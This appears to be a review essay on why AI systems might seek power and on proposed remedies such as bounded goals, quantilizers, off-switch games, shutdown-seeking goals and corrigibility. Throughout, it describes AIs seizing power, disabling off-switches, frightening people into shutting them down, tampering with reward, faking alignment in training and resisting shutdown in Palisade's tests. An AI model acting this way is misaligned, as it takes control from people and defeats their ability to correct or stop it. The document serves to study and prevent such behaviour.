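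These thresholds assume that the AI maximises people's average capacity. Heitzig and Potham's formula would make the AI much more cautious. If each unit is one bit, the population counts as one person, and ξ and η are both 1, an AI with a *k* of 2 would seize power only if its chance of failure were below about one in 10²⁷. A failure would leave people with 60 bits instead of 150, and the formula gives that loss enormous weight. But an AI certain of success would still take over.

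Heitzig and Potham suggest reducing people's dependence on the AI by having it assume a small probability that it will one day start acting at random or even working against people. In the example, if the AI stopped helping, people would have 50 units under "Share" and none after a seizure. An AI that maximised the average would still take over unless it put the chance of its help stopping above 37.5 per cent. Under the cautious formula, almost any chance would make it choose "Share". The designers would have to build in the assumption that the AI might fail people, because an AI sure of its own good intentions would have no reason to make it.

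## Goals with limits and goals of deference

An AI that wants people to have power can always use more resources on their behalf, so even a benevolent goal can favour takeover. Some researchers have looked instead for goals that would leave an AI with little use for power. Such a goal might limit how much the AI wants or how far ahead it looks. It might also make the AI defer to people who want to correct it or switch it off.

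### Why a modest goal may not be enough

A designer can limit a goal by quantity ("make 1,000 paperclips"), by time ("by the end of the year") or by scope ("in this factory"). Bostrom argues that an AI with a limited goal might still gather resources without end. His example is an AI that wants to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can't be completely certain that it counted correctly or that each one meets the specification. If it has no better use for spare resources, it will keep testing the paperclips and acquiring resources for more tests, because each test adds some confidence, though less than the one before. Similarly, an AI that cared only about one factory could always defend it a little better.

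Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, call this behaviour "entrenchment" and trace it to three assumptions:

- The AI maximises expected utility.
- It never gives a possible event a probability of exactly zero, so it is never certain that it has succeeded.
- Its utility depends only on whether it has made *at least* the required number, so surplus paperclips and used-up resources cost it nothing.

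Rewording the goal only partly helps. An AI that wants *exactly* 1,000 paperclips has a reason not to make spares, but it can still recount the ones it has made. A deadline works better because nothing the AI does afterwards can change whether it met the deadline, though an AI that was unsure of the date might keep going.

A small penalty for using resources would also stop the testing. Suppose the AI has a 1 per cent chance of having failed, and each check uses one unit of resources and halves that chance. If the penalty per unit is a millionth of the value of success, the AI stops after 13 checks, because the penalty for a fourteenth would exceed its expected benefit. Bostrom's argument assumes no such penalty. The designer would have to ensure that the penalty also covered resources the AI used through other machines or people.

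### When a bounded goal favours takeover

Suppose the AI in the three-plan example wants to make 1,000 paperclips this year. Under "Share" it succeeds with probability 0.99. With the extra capacity from a successful seizure it succeeds with probability 0.999, and a failed seizure leaves it no chance. If *p* is the chance that a seizure works, the AI prefers "Seize" when

0.999 × *p* > 0.99

This is true when *p* is greater than about 0.991. The threshold for the paperclip maximiser whose output equals its capacity was only 0.56. The bounded AI would be risking nearly everything it wants to gain less than one percentage point. Other versions of the example give other thresholds:

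| Change to the example | Threshold for seizing power |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.991 |
| The task is harder, and "Share" achieves it with probability 0.5 | 0.501 |
| After a failed seizure, people would still make the paperclips with probability 0.9 | 0.909 |
| People withdraw "Share", but would make the paperclips with probability 0.9 if the AI handed over | 0.901 |
| The AI dislikes what a seizure involves by 0.5 per cent of the value of success | 0.996 |
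| The AI dislikes what a seizure involves by 1 per cent of the value of success | Never seizes power |

The second row shows that a bounded goal offers little protection if it is hard to achieve. An AI whose goal was to cure a disease within a year, and which had an even chance of doing so peacefully, would be slightly more willing to seize power than the paperclip maximiser. An AI with an easy goal is easy to bargain with, because even if people withdraw "Share", they can still offer to make the 1,000 paperclips themselves.

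If a takeover is nearly certain to succeed and has no downside for the AI, the AI with the bounded goal seizes power too, because 0.999 is more than 0.99. But it gains so little that a slight dislike of what a takeover involves would stop it. The paperclip maximiser would gain 40 paperclips from a certain takeover, so only a dislike worth more than 40 paperclips would stop it. The inhibitions Carlsmith discusses could therefore be much weaker and still stop an AI whose goal was bounded and easy to achieve.

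A satisficer picks at random among all options that are good enough, so it does not pursue that last small gain. Suppose it accepts any plan that achieves its goal with probability 0.95 or more. If "Seize" works with probability 0.9, it falls short, and the satisficer chooses "Share". If "Seize" works with probability 0.99, both plans are good enough, and the satisficer, which is indifferent between them, chooses "Seize" half the time.

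Developers can also limit how far ahead an AI looks. In myopic training, they do not update the AI using anything that happens after a set time, so training gives it no incentive to make elaborate long-term plans. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites work by Farquhar and colleagues, who combined this with feedback on whether an overseer approved of each step. Language models trained this way avoided a kind of multi-step cheating, for instance in a task where a program's tests come before the program. But an AI trained on approval has little incentive to find good plans that its overseers would not recognise as good.

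### Quantilizers

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed "quantilizers" as another way to stop an AI from pushing its goal to extremes. A quantilizer picks at random from among the better plans that a trusted source might have produced. MIRI, which announced her paper, illustrates the problem with an AI that has to make money on the stock market. A maximiser would pick the most profitable plan, even if that plan crashed the market.

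The designer first chooses a base distribution P, which gives the probability that, say, a careful human trader would choose each plan. The designer also chooses a fraction *q*, such as 0.01. The quantilizer ranks the plans by expected utility, keeps the best ones until their probabilities under P add up to *q*, and picks one of these:

Q(*x*) = P(*x*)/*q* if plan *x* is in the top fraction, and 0 otherwise

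Dividing by *q* makes the probabilities add up to 1. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a version of the rule that also handles ties at the boundary.

The rule limits the harm the AI can do, even if nobody knows which plans are harmful. Let *c*(*x*) be the hidden cost of a plan, which is never negative. The quantilizer chooses no plan with more than 1/*q* times its probability under P, so

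Σ Q(*x*) × *c*(*x*) ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ P(*x*) × *c*(*x*)

With a *q* of 0.01, the expected harm is at most 100 times what it would be if the trusted source chose. If a person in the AI's position would choose "Seize" once in a million times, the quantilizer chooses it at most once in 10,000. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking a random apple from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. Someone who searched the heap for the most extreme apple might do much worse.

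The bound applies to a single decision. If the AI made 10,000 independent decisions, each carrying this much risk, it would have about a 63 per cent chance of seizing power at some point. A designer could instead apply the rule once to a plan for the AI's whole life, but would then need a trusted distribution over such plans.

*Embedded Agency* also raises the question of where trusted distributions come from. Records of human behaviour are one source, but they contain few examples of what people would do with abilities far beyond their own. The quantilizer also cannot use a plan, however good, that the base distribution never produces. A smaller *q* improves performance but weakens the bound, until the quantilizer behaves almost like a maximiser. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* judges that making an AI optimise less would reduce performance too much to be worthwhile. That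 may be right for an AI that does research, but it is less clear for one that trades shares or runs a power station, where a rare disaster could outweigh years of slightly better results.

### The off-switch game

The goals discussed so far leave an AI with less to gain from power, but they do not make it defer to people. An AI could have a reason to defer if it wanted what a person wants but was unsure what that was. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models this idea. In the game, a robot considering an action can disable its off switch and act, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide.

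Let U be the value of the action to the person, with being switched off worth 0. The robot does not know U, but the person does. If the person always decides correctly, the three choices are worth:

Act: E[U]  
Switch off: 0  
Wait: E[max(U, 0)]

Waiting is never worse than the other two, because the person allows the action when U is positive and prevents it when U is negative. Suppose the robot thinks the action has an 80 per cent chance of being worth 10 and a 20 per cent chance of being worth −20. Acting is worth 4 on average, and waiting is worth 8, because the person would stop the action if it were harmful.

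The robot has less reason to defer if the person makes mistakes. If the person decides wrongly with probability *m*, waiting in this example is worth 8 − 12*m*, so the robot waits only if *m* is below one third. If the robot learns more and concludes that the chance of harm is only 2 per cent, it waits only if *m* is below about 4 per cent. A robot that was certain the action was good would gain nothing by waiting, and would lose if the person wrongly stopped it. This is the most important limit on the approach, because a capable AI would keep learning what people want and might become certain while still wrong.

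The original analysis assumed that the robot's beliefs and the person's mistakes follow particular mathematical patterns. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) removes these assumptions and proves that the robot's choice always depends on five statistics. This makes it possible to work out when a given robot would defer, but it does not make the robot defer more often.

The person also has to know enough to decide well. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that an AI has new reasons to disable its off-switch when the AI and its supervisor each see only part of the situation. For example, an AI might see that a valve is safe to open, while its supervisor can't and would switch the AI off as a precaution. Unless the AI could show the supervisor what it had seen, it would serve the supervisor best by disabling the switch. Better communication would therefore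 remove some of the problem.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, is more hopeful. He argues that an urgent request to shut down is strong evidence that carrying on could be catastrophic, and that an AI that cares about people would take it seriously. He compares this to a dog that drops something disgusting when told to, even though it would rather eat it. This answers the objection about certainty if the AI treats people's requests as good evidence. But it gives no reason to expect a paperclip maximiser to obey, since the maximiser would learn only that people dislike its plan.

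### Shutdown as a terminal goal

An off-switch is also useless if people do not press it. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, points out that they may fail to notice that an AI has become dangerous, or may want to keep its benefits. Like Goldstein and Robinson, he considers giving the AI the goal of shutting down, so that it would press the switch itself.

The problem with giving an AI the goal of being shut down is that it would switch itself off at once. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an early version of this goal by Martin and colleagues, in which every state has a negative reward except shutdown, which has a reward of zero. An optimal agent with these rewards goes straight to shutdown, which makes it fairly safe but not very useful.

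Goldstein and Robinson propose making it hard for the AI to shut itself down. For example, people could lock the shutdown button in a safe that only a skilled hacker could open, and offer the AI access in exchange for work. As long as the AI cannot hack the safe, its best way to shut down is to do what people ask. If it learns to hack, it will open the safe and switch itself off, which will warn people that it had gained that ability.

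The goal of shutting down also leaves less room for entrenchment, because an AI that has shut down can't keep checking its work, as one that has made 1,000 paperclips can. Before shutting down, an AI with this goal might still disempower people to prevent them from interfering. Goldstein and Robinson reply that fighting humanity would be a less reliable way to shut down than simply trying to do so.

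Conitzer's version gives the AI a secondary goal, such as helping people, which it pursues when it cannot shut down. The AI runs inside two nested sandboxes, which are software barriers that separate it from other systems. The outer sandbox is as strong as possible, while the inner one is deliberately weak and has the shutdown button just outside it. An AI that gains any ability that would worry people should be able to escape the inner sandbox easily. For instance, visiting a certain public website could open it, so an AI that gained unrestricted access to the web could shut down at once. Solving puzzles about what other people believe could also open it, if the puzzles were easier than manipulating a real person.

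#### Misbehaving in order to be stopped

The main objection, which Nate Soares and colleagues raised in 2015, is that an AI with this goal would manipulate people into switching it off, and frightening them might be the quickest way. In the three-plan example, suppose people promise to switch the AI off after a year's work, and it expects them to keep the promise with probability 0.95. Trying to seize power would get the AI switched off whether or not it succeeded, because it could press the button itself after a success and alarmed people would press it after a failure. So the AI does better by attempting a seizure, however weak it is, than by relying on the promise.

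Goldstein and Robinson reply that people can change these incentives. They suggest responding to bad behaviour with a "slow shutdown", which cuts the AI's computing power until it can do almost nothing, without switching it off. If a failed attempt to seize power meant that the AI never fully shut down, it would try only if its chance of success were above 0.95. The threat might be hard to carry out, because people would have to keep running an AI that had just attacked them. Goldstein and Robinson also suggest using shutdown-seeking AIs mainly to test the development process, before developers build AIs with other goals. The AIs that people went on to use would then lack the protection of a shutdown goal.

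The wording of the goal also matters. An AI that wants only to press the button might disconnect the button so that it can keep pressing it. An AI that wants only to stop existing might choose a method that kills everyone else, and one that regards its copies as parts of itself might try to destroy them all. Conitzer suggests giving the AI the goal of pressing the button and *thereby* shutting down. He adds that people might respond to each early shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox until it no longer worked as a warning, or that they might come to depend on an AI that one day found a way out.

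Training could also produce the wrong goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers an AI that gets some reward for each step towards shutdown. The AI might come to value the steps themselves and stay on to keep taking them.

### No preference about when to stop

Another approach is to make the AI want neither to stop nor to carry on. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems about how hard this is. Roughly, one of them is that an agent will try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it expects a better outcome that way, and will try to get the button pressed if it expects a better outcome from shutting down. The proof assumes that the agent has orderly preferences and does not care about tampering with the button for its own sake.

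Soares and colleagues tried to balance an AI's ordinary goal against a goal of shutting down, so that the AI valued the two equally. This balance is easily upset, because an AI that values two outcomes equally will prefer either one if it improves by a single paperclip. Goldstein and Robinson also expect the exact weighting to be hard to train.

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) instead relies on a lack of preference that remains even if one option improves slightly. Someone may have no preference between a week in the mountains and a week in Rome, and still have none if the Rome trip comes with a free coffee. Thornley wants AIs to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is everything that happens until the AI shuts down. Such an AI might prefer more paperclips to fewer if it will shut down on the same day either way, but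 it has no preference between any two trajectories that end on different days.

Thornley proves that POST, together with other conditions, leads to a property he calls Neutrality, which means that the AI never gives anything up to shift the probability of shutdown from one time to another. Suppose an AI is equally likely to shut down today, having made 10 paperclips, or next week, having made 100. By giving up one paperclip in either case, it could raise the chance of the later shutdown to 90 per cent. An ordinary maximiser would make this trade, because its expected output would rise from 55 to 90. A neutral AI would refuse, because it considers each shutdown time separately and would make fewer paperclips in both cases, 9 instead of 10 today and 99 instead of 100 next week.

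#### Training for neutrality

*Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice* reports tests of a reward function for training this behaviour. The agent repeats the same task many times, and the reward for choosing a given length shrinks each time the agent chooses that length. The agent therefore learns to vary the length and to do as well as it can at each length.

The researchers trained agents to collect coins on small grids, where a button could delay shutdown. They also trained two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on written choices between short and long runs. A neutrality score measures how evenly a model chooses between the two lengths, up to a maximum of 1 bit. The final test used a new kind of question, in which the model could accept a lower expected score for each length to make a later shutdown more likely. Doing so raised its expected score overall.

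| Measure | Qwen before training | Qwen after | Llama before training | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality score | 0.009 | 0.998 | 0.709 | 0.999 |
| Average probability of paying to delay shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Questions on which paying was the likeliest choice | 59.4% | 0.6% | 53.0% | 0% |

Training on simple choices therefore affected how the models handled a new kind of question, which is encouraging. But they still assigned paying a probability of between a fifth and a third, whereas a fully neutral agent would never pay. Llama also generalized too far, becoming reluctant to delay shutdown even when delaying improved its score for both lengths. The models were small and the questions were about hypothetical scores, so these results are weak evidence of how an AI with strong reasons to stay on would behave.

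Thorstad's main objection is that neutral agents perform badly when it would be useful to keep running. In one of his examples, an agent has two steps to collect coins but can press a button to get three more steps. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects more coins, while a neutral one presses it only half the time. If a short run yielded 1 coin and a long run 100, the neutral agent would average 50.5 coins.

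The researchers' measure of usefulness does not count this loss, because it compares an agent only with others that ran for the same time. By that measure, their agents on the grids did 11 and 18 per cent better than agents with an ordinary reward. The researchers defend the measure by arguing that an agent that always chose the longer run would have the kind of preference that leads to resisting shutdown.

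The loss seems tolerable if people decide how long the AI runs. A delivery robot that did not care whether its battery ran out would be a nuisance, but its owner could install an automatic charger. The same indifference would be a more serious problem in an AI that had to keep itself running for years without help, such as one on a distant spacecraft.

A neutral AI could also create AIs that are not neutral, and the researchers admit that POST alone does not rule this out. They reply that exact copies of a neutral AI would be neutral too, and that a neutral AI would not give up anything to hide what it was doing in order to delay shutdown, so people would have a good chance of noticing.

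### Corrigibility as the only goal

Allowing shutdown is one part of corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it. Soares and colleagues define a corrigible AI as one that tolerates or helps attempts to change it or turn it off, does not deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and keeps itself correctable as it develops. Designers usually think of corrigibility as a restriction on an AI that has some other goal. The writer Max Harms proposes making it the AI's only goal.

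The case for making correctability an AI's only goal is that any second goal gives the AI something to protect from correction. A paperclip maximiser with a rule against resisting its programmers has a reason to look for gaps in the rule, whereas an AI that wanted only to be correctable would want to close them. Its tendency to preserve its goals would also help keep it correctable, since the goal it preserved would be to let people change it.

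In the three-plan example, a corrigible AI would choose "Share" while people wanted its help and "Hand over" as soon as they asked. An AI whose goal was human power might refuse to hand over if it thought it could do more for people by staying in charge. A corrigible AI that thought the same would tell them, then do as they said. It would also have no reason to provoke corrections, as long as its goal was to keep people *able* to correct it and not to be corrected as often as possible.

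*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) proposes several ways to train language models towards this goal. In one, an agent learns in simulated environments, where it earns reward according to a mathematical measure of corrigibility that draws on Harms's work. Developers then train a language model on records of the agent's successes. In another, testers try to make the model resist correction, and developers train it on its failures. As with any attempt to train a particular goal, these methods could produce a model that behaves correctably only during training.

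A more basic objection is that a purely corrigible AI has no other values that would make it refuse a terrible order. The goal prevents the AI from taking over for itself, but if the "people" in the example are a single company or a general, the AI would keep them in control and would seize power from everyone else if ordered to. Defenders of the goal can reply that laws and institutions already restrain powerful people, whereas there might be nothing to restrain an AI that refused all correction. This reply is fair as long as the AI does not make its owner stronger than those institutions.

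The AI also has to know who is entitled to correct it. Otherwise a thief could disable a security robot by asking it to shut down. *ShutdownMod* (2026), a method for testing whether AI agents obey shutdown requests, lets the agent check a digital signature before it decides whether to stop.

#### Ranking safety above the task

Some researchers would let the AI keep an ordinary goal but rank accepting correction above it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) separates a small set of safety values from the reward for doing the task, and offers a proof that the safety values always take priority if people are reasonably vigilant. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) links this idea to the off-switch game and to Thornley's proposal. "Non-Archimedean" means that no amount of one good can make up for a loss of another.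 An AI with this ranking would reject "Seize" even if it could get 500 units from the people's resources.

A strict ranking can bring back Bostrom's problem with the 32 paperclips. If the top value is the probability that the off-switch works, the AI can always inspect the switch once more, and no amount of useful work would justify stopping the inspections. The designer therefore has to limit the safety value too, for example by treating any reliability above 99.99 per cent as good enough.

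Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, tries to avoid the conflict between correction and performance by changing how the AI scores its actions. For each action, the AI predicts the reward it would earn if it could then block any change to its goal without giving up any reward. It picks the action with the highest predicted reward and does not plan to raise later predictions. Because the predictions already assume that its goal is protected, the AI gains nothing by actually resisting a change. A paperclip maximiser that scored its actions this way would run its factory as before but would not use any resources to guard its goal.

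Hudson argues that the method works for nearly any goal, and reports that it led to corrigible behaviour on small grids and in language models that were given the new goal in their prompts. The language model result shows that a model can follow such a goal when the prompt describes it, which is easier than making the model keep the goal without that description.

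## Goals acquired in training

The goals considered so far are ones that a designer might choose, but developers do not write a terminal goal into today's AI systems. They train a neural network, whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, to predict text. They then usually train it further by reinforcement learning. Any goals the system has come from this training, and nobody can yet reliably identify them by examining the numbers.

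In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner imagines someone who trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Suppose the AI is a cleaning robot. It might acquire the goal its trainer intended, a proxy that usually goes together with that goal, a desire for the reward itself, or only a collection of habits:

| What the robot acquires | What it might do when left alone with the button |
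|---|---|
| The intended goal, a clean room | Cleans whenever the room gets dirty |
| A proxy, rubbish in the bin | Brings in rubbish from the street, or tips out the bin and fills it again |
| A desire for reward, the pressing of the button | Presses the button and stops anyone from taking it away |
| Habits that particular situations trigger | Picks up any rubbish it happens to see |

All four robots could behave alike during training, so good behaviour there does not tell the trainer which one they have.

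### Which goals training favours

Krakovna and Kramar treat every goal that fits the training as equally likely. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, instead expect an AI to be more likely to learn goals that are more consistently correlated with reward. This gives some hope that AIs will learn the goals their developers intend. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions in English, also followed them in French, which suggests it had learned something like the general idea of following instructions.

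But unintended goals can go together with reward too. Ngo and colleagues describe three ways this could happen:

- People may reward the wrong thing. In one experiment, people rated a simulated claw on how well it grasped a ball. It learned to hover between the ball and the camera, where it only looked as if it was holding the ball. An AI whose raters often have false beliefs might similarly come to want to convince people, whether or not what it tells them is true.
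- The AI may come to care about the feedback process, for example about the number its supervisor records.
- Some feature of the tasks may happen to accompany reward. In one simple game, agents earned rewards by opening boxes, and each box took one key. During training there were more boxes than keys, so every key was worth collecting. When researchers supplied more keys than boxes, the agents went on collecting keys they could not use.

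Training could accidentally make power a terminal goal. Many real tasks require money, computers or other resources, so training an AI on them would repeatedly reward it for pursuing resources. The AI might then come to value resources for their own sake, much as people came to value status.

Training might also fail to instil the limits that make a goal bounded. Ngo and colleagues suggest that training may favour simple goals, and "follow instructions" is simpler than "follow instructions until a certain time". A developer who wanted an AI to care only about this year's output could end up with one that cared about output in every year.

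An AI could learn several goals at once, and the good ones might keep it from acting on the bad ones. Ngo and colleagues doubt this would work reliably. They imagine an AI that wants to be honest and also to make as much money as possible. If its idea of honesty differs even slightly from ours, and it is very good at finding ways to make money, some of those ways will probably count as honest by its standard but not by ours.

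An AI with a long-term goal might also behave well in training only as a means to that goal, because high reward makes people more likely to deploy the AI and makes training less likely to change its goal. Ngo and colleagues call this deceptive alignment. Training would then reinforce whatever goal the AI already had, even if the rewards were perfect. Deceptive alignment requires that the AI already have a long-term goal, understand that it is in training and plan beyond the end of it. Ngo and colleagues consider it an open question how much existing networks plan towards their own goals, but they expect such planning to become much more common.

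An AI that had only a collection of habits might not consistently rank the three plans in the example, "Share", "Seize" and "Hand over". It might bargain when its situation resembled a business deal and attack when it resembled a hacking exercise. It would be less likely to carry out a takeover that needed years of consistent planning, but its behaviour in one setting would be a poor guide to its behaviour in another.

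### The argument that an agent would seize its reward

Rewards are meant to show an agent what people want, but the agent has to work out what earned them. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a very capable agent may conclude that people wanted the reward itself to be sent, and that no observation could disprove this conclusion.

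Their thought experiment, which Cohen explains in the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, assumes away much of the difficulty. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that always correctly measures how good the world is. A camera films the box, and a computer reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent can then form two hypotheses, that its reward equals the number on the box or that its reward equals the number the camera sees.

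The two hypotheses make the same predictions until something comes between the box and the camera. Suppose the box shows 0.4 and the agent holds up a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera. The first hypothesis predicts that the agent will receive 0.4, and the second predicts that it will receive 1. The agent receives 1, because the computer reads the camera's image.

The agent could have reason to try this even if it thinks the second hypothesis is unlikely. Suppose it gives that hypothesis a probability of 10 per cent, plans 1,000 steps ahead and expects the box to stay at 0.4. If it never tries the card, it expects a total reward of about 400. If it tries the card, it loses nothing under the first hypothesis and gets 1,000 under the second, so its expected total is 0.9 × 400 + 0.1 × 1,000, or 460. The calculation would change if people might punish the agent for trying. In the University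 of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen says that if people can think of hypotheses like these, a very advanced agent can be expected to notice them too.

An agent that controls what the camera sees also has a reason to protect that control. Cohen and Hutter argue in an article for The Decoder that the agent could always use more energy to reduce the risk of asteroids, cosmic rays or people damaging the camera. It would therefore compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth. The problem is the same as with Bostrom's 32 paperclips, but worse, because the agent wants the camera to keep seeing a 1 forever and so never finishes its task.

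The three-plan example shows how much this depends on the AI's time horizon. Suppose the AI gets one unit of reward each year until its reward stops for good. Under "Share", people control the reward and have a 1 per cent chance of ending it at the start of each year. After a successful seizure, the chance that something ends the reward is 0.1 per cent a year. After a failed seizure, the AI gets nothing.

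| Years the AI plans ahead | Expected reward under "Share" | Expected reward after a successful seizure | Threshold for seizing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 9.9 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 62.8 | 95.1 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 99.0 | 631.7 | 0.16 |

A reward-seeking AI that looked only ten years ahead would be almost as hard to tempt into seeking power as one with an easy bounded goal, but one that looked a thousand years ahead would accept very poor odds of success. Cohen and colleagues discuss several remedies, including limiting how far the agent looks ahead, imitating people, and using quantilizers, but they have concerns about all of them.

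In a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen uses the argument to estimate the probability of catastrophe. The argument concerns agents capable of taking over the world and depends on six assumptions. Cohen adds up deliberately generous estimates of the ways people might survive: 48 per cent that governments or some other group prevent anyone from deploying such agents, 3 per cent that almost nobody builds them carelessly, and 10 per cent that at least one of the assumptions fails for every carelessly built agent. This leaves a 39 per cent chance of catastrophe. The figures are personal judgements, and the chance of catastrophe would be much lower if trained agents did not try to maximise reward.

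### Turner's objection

Turner argues that reinforcement learning will not generally produce "reward optimizers", which he defines as agents that reliably choose reward without completing their task over completing their task without reward. His reason is that a reward strengthens whatever processes led to it. If a trainer presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in the bin, the reward strengthens the robot's tendencies to recognise rubbish and put it in the bin. It does not strengthen a tendency to seek button presses unless the robot was already trying to get the button pressed.

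Turner argues that training selects for anything that always accompanies reward just as strongly as it selects for getting reward. If an agent earns its reward by reaching the only red object in a maze, training favours agents that seek red objects as much as agents that seek reward. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but it did not produce people whose main aim is to pass on as many genes as possible.

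He adds that a robot that wanted to collect rubbish and understood the button would have a reason not to press it, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons, and it would then collect less rubbish. Goal preservation would therefore keep the robot from becoming a reward-seeker.

An AI that doesn't want reward might still be a danger to its trainer. In a footnote to Turner's essay, Quintin Pope remarks that the AI would probably still want control of the reward button, so that nobody could use it to change the AI's values. An AI that wants reward might take the button from people in order to press it, and an AI that wants to collect rubbish might take it to stop anyone from pressing it. Whether AIs come to want reward is therefore less important for predicting takeover than it first appears.

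Cohen replies to objections like Turner's by arguing that an agent cannot do well at some tasks without deliberately pursuing reward. His example is an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. In its first attempts at each game, it has to form and test theories about what produces reward, then act on the best one. He thinks an agent that had learned to do this in games would at least consider doing it elsewhere and find that it works there too. He also rejects comparisons with people, because people are born with some of their drives and do not get all their goals from reinforcement learning.

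The games show that a very capable agent has to be able to find out what earns reward, but not that it would want reward for its own sake. A person can try to get the highest score in a game without being tempted to alter the scoreboard. But Turner's argument is weaker for language models than for his robot, because a language model has read about rewards, and about AIs that pursue them, before reinforcement learning begins. Training could strengthen those ideas if they ever led to success. Turner has since accepted this point and considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. Even in the original essay, he allowed that training on a wide range of tasks might favour it, since all the tasks have reward in common.

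Language models often exploit flaws in the way developers score them, for example by writing a program that contains the expected answers to its tests instead of solving the problem. This could come from a desire for reward or from a habit of making tests pass. If a model changed the reward mechanism itself, that would be stronger evidence of a desire for reward, but this seems to be rare. When Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tried to lead a model step by step towards rewriting its own reward function, the model did so in far less than 1 per cent of about 33,000 trials.

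### Instrumental reasoning in models' answers

Researchers have also tested whether language models reason as the instrumental convergence thesis predicts. Ngo and colleagues cite two early results. In text-based games about social situations, models trained to maximise the game's reward took the most power-seeking actions. In another study, larger models and models with more training on human feedback were more likely to express a desire to acquire resources and keep their goals.

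InstrumentalEval, a benchmark that He and colleagues introduced in 2025, has 76 tasks in six categories: evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, running copies of oneself, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned, and deception. A second language model scores each answer from 0 to 1 for how far it expresses instrumental reasoning. The "instrumental rate" is the share of answers that score at least 0.5.

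In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) used the benchmark to find out whether reinforcement learning makes this reasoning more common. They tested 16 versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small reasoning model whose developers have released copies from many points in its training. The model first learned from example answers, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally from rewards a program gave for correct solutions, for instance in mathematics or coding.

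| Point in training | Tasks with a score of at least 0.5, out of 76 | Instrumental rate |
|---|---|---|
| After learning from examples | 19 | 25.0% |
| After learning from pairs of answers | 29 | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 17 | 22.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 1,375 | 13 | 17.1% |
| Final version | 9 | 11.8% |

The rate rose at first but ended at less than half its starting value. Between the first version and the last, 13 tasks fell below 0.5 and only 3 rose above it. The rate also fell in a larger model from the same family, with 32 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, from 35.5 to 22.4 per cent. More reinforcement learning therefore does not always produce more of this reasoning. This fits the view that a model learns what its particular rewards reinforce, since solving mathematics problems gives it little practice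 in evading shutdown.

Alparslan and colleagues also considered whether the tasks' wording could explain the pattern. They labelled each task by whether it described the behaviour in openly harmful language, mentioned a benefit to society, or presented people as an obstacle. Together these features explained about 15 per cent of the variation in scores, and the effect of harmful language had no consistent direction during training.

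The judge is a bigger source of doubt. The researchers used GPT-4o, and when they had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge the same answers, the two models' judgements matched on an average of only 69 per cent. They matched on 88 per cent for the final version but only 55 per cent at the peak, so the height of the peak is very uncertain. The researchers also cut off answers at 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words). Reinforcement learning often makes models reason at greater length, so the limit may have cut more from the later versions' answers.

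A high score on this benchmark means that a judge recognised instrumental reasoning in a model's output. As Alparslan and colleagues point out, it does not establish that the model has a matching goal or would behave the same way in other settings. A model trained on many villains' speeches can write a convincing one without sharing the villain's goals, just as a novelist can.

### Tests of resistance to shutdown

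A test that lets a model act is more informative than one that only asks it to write. Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research had models work through a series of questions. Partway through, they told each model that its next request for a question would run a script that shut it down. They counted the model as resisting if it still answered later questions. They concluded that some leading systems can resist shutdown in some situations, and that this resistance may be difficult to eliminate.

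Thorstad thinks most of the results for twelve of the models could equally count as evidence against widespread resistance. He is also reluctant to treat the findings as strong evidence about cases where the request to shut down and the reasons for it are both clear. If a model is instructed to answer questions and then notified that it is about to shut down, it might be unclear which matters more to the people in charge.

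Thorstad separates three claims that people may confuse. The first is that some present systems resist shutdown in some situations. The second is that some future systems probably will too, unless developers do a great deal to prevent it. The third, which is the one that matters for catastrophe, is that future systems will probably resist shutdown even when continuing would lead to an existential disaster. A model that skips a shutdown script to finish a set of questions gives little support to the third claim, because nothing terrible happens if it continues.

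The motive behind resistance also matters, and researchers could investigate it by changing the test. The table gives the behaviour one would expect from three possible motives:

| Possible motive | Shutdown comes after the last question | Shutdown comes with questions left | Questions are left, but people clearly want shutdown to come first |
|---|---|---|---|
| To survive for its own sake | Resists | Resists | Resists |
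| To finish the questions | Complies | Resists | Resists |
| To follow instructions, without knowing which has priority | Complies | May resist | Complies |

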